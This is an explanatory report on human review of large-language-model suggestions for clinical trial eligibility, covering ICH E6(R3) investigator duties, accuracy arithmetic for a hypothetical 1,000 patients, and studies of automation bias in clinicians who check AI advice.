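# Human review of AI eligibility suggestions for clinical trials, and when to pause automated matching

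## How AI trial matching works and who decides eligibility

A clinical trial tests a treatment on people, and its protocol, the document that sets out how the trial runs, lists who may take part. Inclusion criteria specify what a patient must have, such as a diagnosis or a recent scan. Exclusion criteria rule patients out, often because the treatment could harm them or because a second illness would make the results harder to interpret. Before anyone approaches a patient, someone has to check the medical record against the main criteria. Research coordinators still do most of this prescreening by hand. *Translating evidence into practice* (Syed, Hamidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it took coordinators at UT Health San Antonio in Texas about 20 minutes per patient, and longer for complex cases. Much of the information they need, such as symptoms, other illnesses and a clinician's impression,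 is in free-text notes, which ordinary database queries search poorly.

In AI trial matching, software reads those notes first. The software is now usually a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text that can answer questions about a document. It suggests who may be eligible, and a coordinator or clinician checks the suggestion. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, built one such system, called RECTIFIER. *Artificial Intelligence Accurately Screens Heart Failure Patients for Clinical Trial Eligibility*, published by the hospital group, reports that its researchers found the approach promising but in need of safeguards. Cleveland Clinic has studied Dyania Health's Synapsis AI, which combines coded data with free text, according to the clinic's *AI Can Unlock EHR Data to Determine Trial Eligibility*. UT Health San Antonio adapted TrialGPT, an open-source system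 from 2024, to run on its own servers.

These evaluations do not establish that a hospital relies on the tool from day to day. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* ranks recruitment and eligibility as the most mature use of AI in running trials, but it also reports that nobody has shown whether TrialGPT's gains in testing carry over to routine work at trial sites.

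### From the record to a suggestion

An invented patient, a 71-year-old woman with heart failure, might be screened for COPILOT-HF, a real trial in which Mass General Brigham tested RECTIFIER. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Trials*, a talk by one of the investigators (Blood, 2025), lists the main entry criteria. Patients had to be between 18 and 90, with a documented diagnosis of heart failure and an ejection fraction (the share of blood the left ventricle pumps out with each beat) measured in the past 24 months. If their ejection fraction was above 50%, the trial excluded patients who already took an SGLT2 inhibitor, a class of drug common in heart failure care, or who could not tolerate one.

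The first step needs no language model. The ClinicalTrials.Veeva registry entry for *Manual Versus AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Screening Using Large-Language Models (MAPS-LLM)* describes a structured query that searches the coded fields of the hospital's data warehouse for possible candidates. The woman passes this step because her age and diagnosis fit, her ejection fraction is 55%, and her medication list shows no SGLT2 inhibitor. But she is ineligible because she stopped taking one after repeated infections, which is recorded only in the free text of a cardiology letter from last winter.

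The next step is retrieval. The software searches her record, which may run to hundreds of notes, for passages relevant to each criterion and passes only those to the language model. One reason for this is cost. Blood puts the expense without retrieval at roughly 150 times as much. But if the search misses the cardiology letter, the model won't see the intolerance recorded there. The same happens if the letter was never among the documents searched. The San Antonio system used only progress notes, the clinician's narrative of each visit, so it could not find a fact recorded only in an imaging report.

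The model then judges each criterion as met, not met or unknown, and a further rule combines these judgements into one suggestion about the patient. The San Antonio system gives each patient a total score, from below 0 for clear ineligibility to close to 3 for a strong fit, and treats 2 or more as a match. It therefore missed two eligible patients who scored about 1.7. A hospital that lets unknowns through will approach more patients who turn out to be ineligible, while one that treats them as failures will miss eligible patients with incomplete records. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* describes a system that puts ambiguous cases in their own category, emails the investigator to ask for the missing fact and then classifies the patient again. The system has been tested only on synthetic cases.

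A tool can be accurate on each criterion and still misjudge many patients. The 2026 review *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* reports that RECTIFIER answered thirteen questions from the notes in COPILOT-HF with 97.9% to 100% accuracy, depending on the criterion, compared with 91.7% to 100% for study staff. If a tool is right 98% of the time on each of thirteen criteria and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all thirteen right for an eligible patient is 0.98 to the thirteenth power, or 77%. At 87.3%, the criterion-level accuracy that TrialGPT reached in its original tests, the chance falls to 17%. Real errors cluster in hard records, so the true loss is probably smaller. Still, a rule that requires patients to pass every criterion loses many eligible patients even when error rates are small. One wrong answer is also enough to match an ineligible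 patient who fails only one criterion, like the woman with the cardiology letter.

### From the suggestion to enrolment

A coordinator now opens the woman's chart and checks the suggestion. Human review depends on this step, and automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking or to miss what the system did not flag, can make it worthless. If the coordinator finds the letter, the process stops. If not, someone from the study team calls the woman, explains the trial and asks whether she would like to take part. The investigator or a delegated staff member then takes her through informed consent. Formal screening follows, with the examinations and laboratory tests required by the protocol. She enters the trial only after the last step, eligibility confirmation, in which the investigator decides that she meets every criterion.

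Good Clinical Practice, the international standard for trials in people, sets out who is responsible for these steps. The current edition, E6(R3), comes from the International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together drug regulators and industry. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) is the consolidated text. In the European Union, the principles and Annex 1, which contains the detailed duties, took effect in July 2025. Annex 2, which covers remote visits, routine care and real-world data, takes effect in January 2027. The British government's guidance, *Clinical trials for medicines*, requires sponsors and investigators to give the annexes due regard.

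The investigator is the person responsible for the conduct of the trial. *ICH E6R2 to ICH E6R3 Comparison* (2025), from ACRP, an association of clinical research professionals, shows that E6(R3) expanded this definition to include responsibility for the investigator's trial participants. Responsibility for eligibility follows from several clauses of Annex 1 taken together. The investigator should follow the protocol, including its eligibility criteria, and may depart from it only to remove an immediate hazard to participants. A qualified physician who is an investigator or sub-investigator should be responsible for medical decisions in the trial. The investigator should also review, in good time, any data that could affect eligibility, including results from outside laboratories and other institutions' records.

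The investigator may delegate tasks to others, such as a coordinator or a vendor's staff, but retains ultimate responsibility throughout. The investigator should make sure that delegates are qualified, keep a record of who they are, and oversee them as closely as the risk to participants and the importance of the data require. Software cannot share this responsibility, so if the model, the coordinator and the formal screening all miss the woman's intolerance, the investigator is still responsible for her enrolment.

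When a hospital deploys a computerised system specifically for trials, Annex 1 makes the investigator or institution responsible for validating it before use, in proportion to the risk. Validation should cover both the standard functions and the settings for the particular protocol, and later changes should be validated too. A new version of the language model or a reworded question about SGLT2 inhibitors would reasonably count as such a change. The investigator or institution remains responsible even if the hospital buys the system from a vendor.

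The sponsor, the company or institution in overall charge of the trial, also checks eligibility. Its monitors, who visit the sites or inspect them remotely, should verify that the investigator enrols only eligible participants, but a participant may already have had the treatment by the time they check.

### False matches and missed matches

A matching tool can make two kinds of error. It makes a false match when it suggests an ineligible patient as eligible, and a missed match when it rules out an eligible patient or does not list them.

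A false match caught early usually means only a few lost minutes for a coordinator and perhaps an awkward telephone call. If it is caught later, the patient has gone through an unnecessary clinic visit and tests, and is disappointed. At worst, the patient enrols and receives a treatment that the protocol bars them from for their own safety. The San Antonio evaluation had three false matches. One was a patient with a recent worsening of heart disease, whom the protocol excluded on safety grounds. The other two had Lewy body disease, which the system misclassified as psychosis related to Alzheimer's disease. If patients like these two had enrolled, the trial's results would have partly described people with a different illness. Annex 1 classes a protocol breach as important when it may significantly affect a participant's safety or the reliability of the data, and a wrong enrolment can affect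 both.

A missed match first harms the patient, who never hears of a trial that might have helped. For someone who has run out of standard treatments, this can be worse than a false match. Missed matches also harm the trial. Nearly 40% of trial sites recruit too few people, and recruitment delays can lengthen a study by one to six months, according to background figures in *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026). If the misses cluster in one group, such as patients with short records because they rarely see a doctor, the sample will be skewed, whereas E6(R3) asks for participants who represent the people the treatment is for. Only about one in six of the studies reviewed in that paper addressed bias at all.

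Consent, formal screening, eligibility confirmation and monitoring all come after prescreening, and each gives someone another chance to notice a false match. A patient whom the software has automatically excluded goes through none of them, so these steps can't catch a wrongful exclusion. Slow recruitment might make a sponsor suspicious, but it would not reveal which patients the software had wrongly excluded.

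### What the accuracy figures mean for 1,000 patients

Suppose a hospital runs a matching tool on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are eligible for the trial. Yin and colleagues searched the literature from January 2018 to June 2024 and combined the results of studies in which AI screened patients for trials. Using their results to estimate how well the hospital's tool will do requires three measures.

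Sensitivity is the share of eligible patients whom the tool flags. The pooled sensitivity is 0.91, so the tool flags 91 of the 100 eligible patients and misses 9. Specificity is the share of ineligible patients whom the tool leaves out. The pooled specificity is 0.74, so the tool leaves out 666 of the 900 ineligible patients and flags the other 234. The reviewer therefore receives a list of 325 patients. Positive predictive value is the share of patients on that list who are eligible, which is 91 divided by 325, or 28%.

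The tool finds nine in ten eligible patients, but most of its suggestions are wrong because ineligible patients outnumber eligible ones by nine to one, so even a modest error rate among them produces more false matches than correct ones. The proportion of wrong suggestions rises when eligibility is rarer. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients were eligible, the same tool would flag 18 of them along with 255 ineligible patients, and 7% of its suggestions would be right. The reviewer's work can therefore differ greatly from one trial to the next even when the vendor reports the same sensitivity and specificity.

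The list is still useful because it lets the coordinator skip 675 of the 1,000 charts. Those 675 include the 9 missed matches, about one in 75, so anyone is unlikely to find them by chance.

The pooled specificity is also very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.33 to 0.94, which means between 54 and 603 false matches in the example. The interval for sensitivity is narrower, from 0.84 or 0.85 (the abstract and main text differ) to 0.95, which means between 5 and 16 missed patients.

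The trade publication McKnight's Senior Living reported on an earlier accuracy study with a test set of 1,894 patients. Measured against the answers of expert clinicians, RECTIFIER had a sensitivity of 92.3% and a specificity of 93.9%, while study staff without AI reached 90.1% and 83.6%. The San Antonio system had a sensitivity of 81.8% and a specificity of 97.8% on 149 patients. The table applies each pair of figures to the same 1,000 people.

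| Source of the figures | Eligible patients flagged | Missed matches | False matches | Share of suggestions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, pooled | 91 | 9 | 234 | 28% |
| Same sensitivity, specificity at 0.33 | 91 | 9 | 603 | 13% |
| Same sensitivity, specificity at 0.94 | 91 | 9 | 54 | 63% |
| RECTIFIER, accuracy study | 92 | 8 | 55 | 63% |
| Study staff, same accuracy study | 90 | 10 | 148 | 38% |
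| San Antonio system | 82 | 18 | 20 | 80% |

Screening by study staff, which has its own row in the table, is the real alternative to AI matching. People who screen charts by hand also produce false matches and miss patients. In San Antonio, a manual screener found only 4 of 11 eligible patients, while the software found 9. Because the sample was so small, the confidence interval for the software's sensitivity is wide, from 52% to 95%.

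The pooled row describes a typical published result reasonably well, but it is a poor forecast for a particular hospital. Differences between studies account for over 90% of the variation in the results, and Yin and colleagues ask readers to treat the averages as descriptive summaries. In their review, 77% of the studies were retrospective, and they found signs that small studies with flattering results were more likely to be published. The pooled figures also don't describe a single set of tools, because different studies supplied the different averages. A tool's overall accuracy, the share of all patients it classifies correctly, must lie between its sensitivity and its specificity, yet the pooled accuracy of 0.95 is higher than both. For the running example, the accuracy would be 76%.

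Accuracy is a bad guide here because a program that marked all 1,000 patients ineligible would be 90% accurate but would find none of the 100 eligible patients.

### What the RECTIFIER trial measured

Retrospective studies compare a tool's answers with an answer key. Mass General Brigham went further and randomised patients to AI-assisted or manual screening, in a study published as a research letter in *JAMA* in February 2025, according to HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025). Of 4,476 patients with heart failure, 2,242 went to AI-assisted screening and 2,234 to manual screening. Staff spent the same number of hours each week on each group. In the manual group, they read the charts themselves. In the AI-assisted group, the AI tool RECTIFIER assessed the records first, and staff then gave the charts it had passed a "short and rapid review",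 according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds*. Patients selected by either method then received a call from someone who had not screened them and did not know which method had selected them.

With AI-assisted screening, 458 patients were judged eligible, compared with 284 with manual screening. Of the patients who enrolled, 35 came from the AI-assisted group and 19 from the manual group. This is the best evidence so far that an AI screening tool speeds up recruitment in a working trial.

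The gain seems to come from screening more charts. Blood's slides show nearly the same eligibility rate in both groups, between 20.7% and 21.7% for men and for women. If those rates are per chart screened, staff screened roughly 1,300 charts by hand and about 2,200 with the tool in the same hours. The share of eligible patients who enrolled was also similar, at 7.6% with AI and 6.7% without.

Neither the hospital's account nor Blood's slides give the number of suggestions that staff changed, the share of RECTIFIER's wrong suggestions that they caught, or how many of the 458 an independent expert would have called eligible. The main endpoint was the number of patients whom the process judged eligible, so a team that approved every suggestion would score at least as well as one that read each chart carefully. Staff reviewed only the charts that the tool had passed, so the trial gives no count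 of eligible patients among those the tool rejected. Using different callers in the second stage protected the comparison of enrolment from bias, but it could not test the staff's earlier chart review.

Three of the lead researchers, including Blood, hold equity in AIwithCare, a company in the field. This is a reason to want the missing numbers from someone else, but not to dismiss a randomised result. How much review is needed also depends on the risks of the host trial. COPILOT-HF aimed to start patients on heart failure drugs already supported by good evidence, so a false match probably did limited harm. A quick review that is good enough for such a programme could be far too thin for a first trial of a toxic cancer drug.

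## How often clinicians accept wrong AI advice

The accounts of the RECTIFIER trial do not report how many of the tool's wrong suggestions the staff caught, which is the most important number for human review. Most of the research described here instead studied radiologists reading mammograms, pathologists estimating tumour content, and doctors and nurses working through written cases. Clinicians in these experiments accepted wrong advice often enough that a hospital should not assume its reviewers will catch errors. It is harder to say how often clinicians would accept wrong advice in ordinary work, because most of the studies are small and artificial and they measure different things. One randomised trial did test the prescreening of cancer patients, and its staff both followed wrong AI suggestions and overruled correct ones.

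### Errors of commission and omission

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, traces the idea of automation bias to aviation research. The term covers errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

Either error could affect the invented heart failure patient from the previous section, whose intolerance of SGLT2 inhibitors appears only in a cardiology letter. If the tool states that she has no such intolerance and the coordinator agrees without looking further, the coordinator makes an error of commission. If the tool lists only the problems it has found, and the coordinator takes an empty list to mean there are none, the coordinator makes an error of omission. The coordinator has a statement to check in the first case, but in the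 second, nothing on the screen suggests opening the letter.

Coordinators can't catch missed matches if they never see the patients the tool has ruled out. Telling them to be more careful won't fix this, because the fault lies in how the hospital has arranged the work.

### What a study has to compare

A clinician who gives a wrong answer after reading wrong advice might have been wrong anyway. To show automation bias, researchers need to know how clinicians would have judged the same cases without that advice.

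Suppose coordinators judge 100 difficult charts. They get 70 right working alone, 90 with correct advice, and 50 with wrong advice, so wrong advice leads to 20 more errors than working alone. Researchers who compared only correct advice with wrong advice would report a gap of 40 charts, half of which is the benefit of correct advice. Researchers who only counted agreement might report that coordinators accepted wrong advice on 50 charts, even though the coordinators would have got as many as 30 of those wrong by themselves.

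Comparing reviewers' decisions after right and wrong advice measures how their judgement changes when the tool is wrong, which is useful to a hospital that already uses one. The comparison cannot show whether the reviewers would have done better without a tool.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure that Goddard and colleagues proposed in a 2012 review of automation bias. It counts "negative consultations", cases in which a clinician was right at first and changed to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. In the studies Goddard and colleagues reviewed, which covered several specialties, the rate was 6% to 11%. *Stuck on Suggestions* also cites a pooled estimate from a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that wrong advice raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%. If that is a relative increase, as the wording suggests, clinicians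 who would get 20 cases in 100 wrong unaided would get about 25 wrong after wrong advice.

These figures are best treated as historical. Rosbach and colleagues name five studies of negative consultations from Goddard's review. The studies date from 1999 to 2006, and most concern a choice between a few fixed answers. Software at the time did not read a patient's whole record and write a fluent explanation of its conclusion. Sánchez thinks fluent, assured language may make automation bias more likely, but says none of the studies he found tested this directly.

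### When the advice is wrong

The largest effects come from a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers simulated category suggestions, which the radiologists believed came from a newly developed AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

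Sánchez doubts that the effect would be as large in routine screening, because the readings had no consequences for any patient and the error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. The objection about error rate is weaker for trial matching. In the example of 1,000 patients, at the pooled accuracy figures, 234 of the tool's 325 suggestions (72%) were wrong. A coordinator who reviews suggestions about whole patients may therefore see far more wrong advice than Dratsch's radiologists did, and will probably learn to distrust it. A coordinator who checks single criteria, which a good tool gets right 98% of the time, is more like the radiologists after their first ten mammograms, when all the advice had been correct and they had no warning of the next error.

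People sometimes keep following a tool after learning that it is unreliable. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 68 clinicians (59 registered nurses and 9 physicians) 21 short invented cases, each with an AI diagnosis and recommendation. For each participant, 10 recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. After every case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct and won or lost points accordingly. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748).

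The clinicians did not accept every recommendation. They accepted about 84% of the correct ones, and they trusted the wrong ones less than the correct ones, by about three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale. Some may have doubted the wrong advice and accepted it anyway, although the analysis did not link trust and acceptance person by person. For a hospital, asking coordinators how far they trust the tool is therefore a poor substitute for looking at what they do with its suggestions.

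Nobody in that experiment judged the cases without AI, so the 50% shows how often participants accepted wrong advice, but not how often the advice caused their error. Many of the nurses may not have known the right diagnosis anyway, because nurses do not ordinarily make all such diagnoses on their own. The participants also came from a paid online panel that did not verify their professional credentials. The result is still worrying for trial matching, because the first reviewer is often a coordinator rather than a physician, and someone who could not have judged a criterion alone is poorly placed to check the AI's answer to it.

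### How a suggestion pulls a judgement

A reviewer can be misled without accepting the AI's answer outright. One way this happens is anchoring, in which people give too much weight to the first figure they see and adjust too little from it. Rosbach and colleagues measured this in 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with estimates from a working AI system that was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

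For each image, the researchers compared an expert's first estimate I, the AI's estimate A and the expert's final estimate F. They calculated reliance on the AI as

R = |F − I| / (|F − I| + |F − A|)

R is 0 for an expert who ignores the AI and 1 for an expert who adopts its figure. If an expert first says 20%, the AI says 40% and the expert settles on 30%, R is 0.5. The average was 0.51, so the experts moved about halfway towards the AI. They still moved towards it when its advice was poor, but by less.

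Averaging one's own estimate with the AI's is often sensible when the two are equally good, but it is dangerous when a decision depends on a threshold. Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the level that one kind of DNA test requires. An expert who moves from 20% to 30% after seeing the AI's figure of 40% has rejected that figure but still crossed the threshold. Trial criteria contain many such thresholds. A coordinator wavering between two grades for a patient's fitness needs little persuasion to choose the qualifying grade after seeing that the AI chose it.

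In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the expert switched to the AI's side of the 25% line. These switches corrected a wrong answer 29 times and made a correct answer wrong 38 times, so on this measure following the AI did slightly more harm than good. The experts' estimates were still closer to the truth on average with AI than without it, so a hospital that looks only at average error could miss this harm.

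Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is the 38 answers that experts changed from right to wrong after wrong AI advice, divided by all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right. The rate must be higher among cases where the AI was wrong and the expert had been right. However, the AI may not have caused all 38 changes, because people who estimate the same image twice will sometimes fall on different sides of a cutoff by chance, and no group of experts repeated the task without AI to show how often this happens.

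Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. Experts changed 19 right answers to wrong ones with the countdown and 19 without it. Their wrong answers missed the true figure by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19 without it. Their average reliance on the AI also rose under the countdown, from 0.48 to 0.54. Choudhury and colleagues gave one of their two groups 45 seconds per case and found almost the same acceptance of wrong advice in both, but the groups saw different cases. So there is some evidence that time pressure makes reviewers rely more on the AI, but little that it makes them accept wrong advice more often. A countdown is also a rough approximation of the pressure on a coordinator. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pressure in a real laboratory comes from the number of cases waiting.

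### When the tool flags nothing

Researchers have paid less attention to errors of omission, where the AI misses something, though these may matter more in trial matching. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

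Unlike most of the others, this study compared the same readers with and without the tool. They found fewer of these cancers with it, so difficult images alone cannot explain the loss. But the sample was very small, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors, so a hospital could not apply the resulting rate to its own staff. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs confirming, which seems right.

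Prescreening is very similar. A coordinator who read the whole chart by hand might have found the cardiology letter, but one who reads only the extracts the tool retrieved cannot find it, however carefully they read.

### Experience and training

Experienced clinicians usually resist wrong advice better, but the studies disagree about how much. In Dratsch's study, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 37 percentage points among the most experienced radiologists and by 60 among the least experienced. With those suggestions, even the most experienced radiologists answered incorrectly more often than correctly.

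In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast imaging cases, without images. Each case had two versions, one with a sound AI estimate of the cancer risk and one with a misleading estimate that differed from the sound one by 33 to 80 percentage points. Every resident saw one version of each case, and the researchers balanced the versions between residents, so differences in difficulty between cases cannot account for the result. Overall, residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, in 84.0% of cases with a sound estimate and 67.3% of cases with a misleading one.

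Almost all of that loss came from the ten junior residents, whose accuracy fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. The ten senior residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, went from 90.7% to 89.3%. The juniors' accuracy fell most on cancers, where they chose the right step 92% of the time when the AI estimate was sound but only 48% when it was misleading.

Atman's result may differ from Dratsch's partly because Atman's residents read a written description of each finding, and someone who knew the rules could work out the answer from it. Dratsch's radiologists had to judge the images themselves. If this is right, an experienced coordinator should be well protected against wrong advice on a criterion with a clear rule, such as a scan within the past 24 months, and less so on one that calls for judgement. But Atman's study had only ten residents in each group, and the seniors differed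 from the juniors in more than the rotation. The study also had no group without AI, and the juniors were weak on some tasks even with good advice.

The juniors did notice a problem with the misleading estimates. Their median confidence in the AI was 4 out of 5 for sound estimates and 3 for misleading ones, while the seniors' median fell from 5 to 1. In 19.4% of the cases that residents classified correctly despite a misleading estimate, they still followed the AI on what to do about the case. Similarly, a coordinator could note a doubtful result in the chart and still pass the patient because the tool did.

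The effect of experience was smaller among the pathologists. Rosbach grouped them into four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15, and reliance on the AI was 0.06 lower with each step up, on the scale from 0 to 1. Experts who felt sure of their first estimate also relied on the AI a little less, while those who felt sure of their answer after seeing the AI's figure relied on it more. These associations do not show that confidence causes reliance, but they are a reason not to take a reviewer's confidence as proof that the reviewer has checked the AI's suggestion.

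Training in AI use is the obvious remedy for reviewers who lack experience. Qazi's 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, enrolled 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included critically evaluating a language model's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

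Assessors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the reasoning. Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed-advice group received sound advice in three cases, so if the whole loss fell on the other three, it averaged about 28 points per case. This group also chose the right leading diagnosis less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

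The 20-hour course did not fully protect these physicians from wrong AI advice. Sánchez points out that the trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have done much worse, or the same. Hospitals should not conclude that training is useless, but they can fairly conclude that a training certificate is not enough evidence that a reviewer will catch errors.

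Clinicians may also lose skill once a tool takes over part of their work. Sánchez reports a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for precancerous growths called adenomas during colonoscopy. In procedures done without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their centres introduced an AI detection tool, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study only compared results before and after the tool arrived, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall. Sánchez's review gives no comparable figure for trial coordinators. But if coordinators learn to catch bad suggestions by reading many charts in full, they may slowly lose that ability in a job that consists of approving suggestions.

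The table shows what each experiment compared with wrong or missing advice. Only the eye-tracking study and Rosbach's had clinicians judge the cases without AI.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Right advice | Correct readings fell from 80–82% to 20–46%, depending on experience |
| Eye-tracking study | 10 breast screening readers | No AI | Sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on cancers the AI missed |
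| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | Their own earlier estimates without AI | 38 of 560 estimates changed from right to wrong |
| Atman and colleagues | 20 radiology residents | Right advice on the same cases | Correct next steps fell from 84.0% to 67.3% |
| Qazi's trial | 44 AI-trained physicians | Right advice on the same cases | Reasoning score fell from 84.9% to 73.3% |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 59 nurses and 9 physicians | Right advice on other cases | Accepted 50% of wrong advice and about 84% of right advice |

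### Reasons to think the problem is smaller

The loss in Qazi's trial may reflect the effect of bad information in general, not of AI in particular. Physicians would presumably reason less well after reading a wrong diagnosis from any source, and the trial had no group that received the same errors from a textbook or a colleague. Sánchez describes an experiment that gives this view some support. Physicians received identical wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels.

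The objection that a human adviser would have had the same effect is a good argument against the claim that machines have a special influence over doctors. It is much less reassuring to someone who runs a review, because a patient whom the coordinator wrongly passes is no better off. If people are simply bad at setting aside wrong information once they have read it, teaching reviewers how language models work will help less than having them check the original record before the suggestion influences their judgment.

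Some clinicians are also far more resistant to AI advice than the nurses in Choudhury's experiment. In a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, which Choudhury and colleagues cite, 223 dermatologists classified images with AI advice. They relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice, but mostly they relied on their own judgment. The dermatologists were working within their specialty, whereas most of Choudhury's participants were judging cases outside their usual role. Reviewers seem to give the AI's answer less weight when the question is closer to their own expertise. This fits the results on experience and supports assigning each eligibility criterion to a reviewer with relevant expertise.

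A tool can also mislead people in some cases and still do more good than harm. Sánchez reports the results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and the rate of cancers that surfaced between screening rounds was no worse with AI. The trial is far larger than any of these experiments on automation bias. It measured the total effect of a good tool, not what happened when the tool erred, so it does not refute them. But it shows that test sets full of planted errors are a poor guide to a tool's overall value.

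Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make the most direct claim that doctors in practice do not copy AI, in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. They ran a randomised trial in China with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals. A chatbot interviewed patients before they saw the specialist and wrote a report with a history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The researchers then trained a program to tell from a specialist's notes whether the consultation had included a chatbot report. The program did no better than chance, scoring 0.57 where 1 is perfect (P = 0.81). They take this as compelling evidence that the specialists had not simply adopted what the chatbot wrote.

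The trial is better evidence that a hospital can make copying difficult than that doctors are not tempted to copy. The researchers had the specialists view each report on the patient's phone so that nobody could paste it into the notes, and the specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on it. Nobody planted errors in the reports, so the trial could not show what a specialist does with a wrong one. A program that looks for overall differences between two sets of notes would also be unlikely to detect that a doctor had taken over a single mistaken diagnosis. The specialists' notes on history, diagnosis and tests disagreed with the report in only 3% to 6% of cases and agreed in about two-thirds, while the rest were blank. The notes don't show whether the specialists followed the report or reached the same conclusions by themselves.

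### Rejecting advice that is right

A reviewer who distrusted every AI suggestion would avoid automation bias but would be of little use, because they would also reject correct advice. In trial matching, this under-reliance harms eligible patients who never hear about a trial.

In Choudhury's experiment, participants rejected 112 of the 680 correct recommendations (16.5%) by the researchers' count, which treats a missing answer as a rejection. In 26 of those 112 cases, time ran out before the participant answered. Excluding missing answers, participants rejected 13.2% of the correct recommendations and accepted 51.7% of the wrong ones.

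In the example of 1,000 patients, the tool suggested 325, of whom 91 are eligible and 234 are not. At these rates, a reviewer would reject 13.2% of the correct suggestions, losing 12 eligible patients and keeping 79, and would accept 51.7% of the wrong ones, passing 121 ineligible patients. The review would improve the list, shortening it from 325 patients to 200 and raising the eligible share from 28% to 40%. But the trial would have lost 21 of its 100 eligible patients, 9 to the tool and 12 to the reviewer. These figures are an illustration and not a forecast, because the rates come from nurses judging invented diagnoses, not coordinators reading charts.

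Doctors can also fail to benefit from a tool that is better than they are. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians, half of them with access to GPT-4, worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have asked poor questions, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. The trial did not test these explanations, so it does not prove under-reliance, but physicians who used the model well would very likely have scored higher.

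Under-reliance complicates the design of a review. If a hospital urges its coordinators to be more sceptical, they may accept fewer false matches but also reject more eligible patients. A hospital that measures only false matches will miss any increase in wrongly rejected patients.

### Human review in cancer trial prescreening

The study closest to the subject is a randomised trial of cancer trial prescreening, which Parikh, Kolla and colleagues published in *Nature Communications*. This account relies on two descriptions of the study, neither of them independent: the university's press release, Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials*, and a LinkedIn post by Ravi Parikh, one of the two first authors, which OncoDaily reprinted as *Ravi B. Parikh: How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility*.

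The researchers used hundreds of past patient records from a single cancer centre to compare research staff working alone, AI working alone, and staff working with AI. Staff with AI were right 76% of the time and staff alone 71%, a difference that Parikh describes as significant. AI alone was less accurate than staff alone, according to Winship Cancer Institute. Staff with AI were still wrong about a quarter of the time, so human review does not guarantee a correct result.

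The average combines very different results for individual criteria. On tumour biomarkers, the molecular features that determine whether many modern cancer drugs can work, staff with AI reached 91% and staff alone 81%. AI also helped with cancer staging. On ECOG performance status, a scale of how well a patient manages daily life, staff did worse with AI than without it. Neither Parikh nor the university says how much worse. Performance status depends on a clinician's judgement, and notes may describe it without giving a grade, which could make it hard for software to assess and leave staff more easily swayed by the AI's suggestion.

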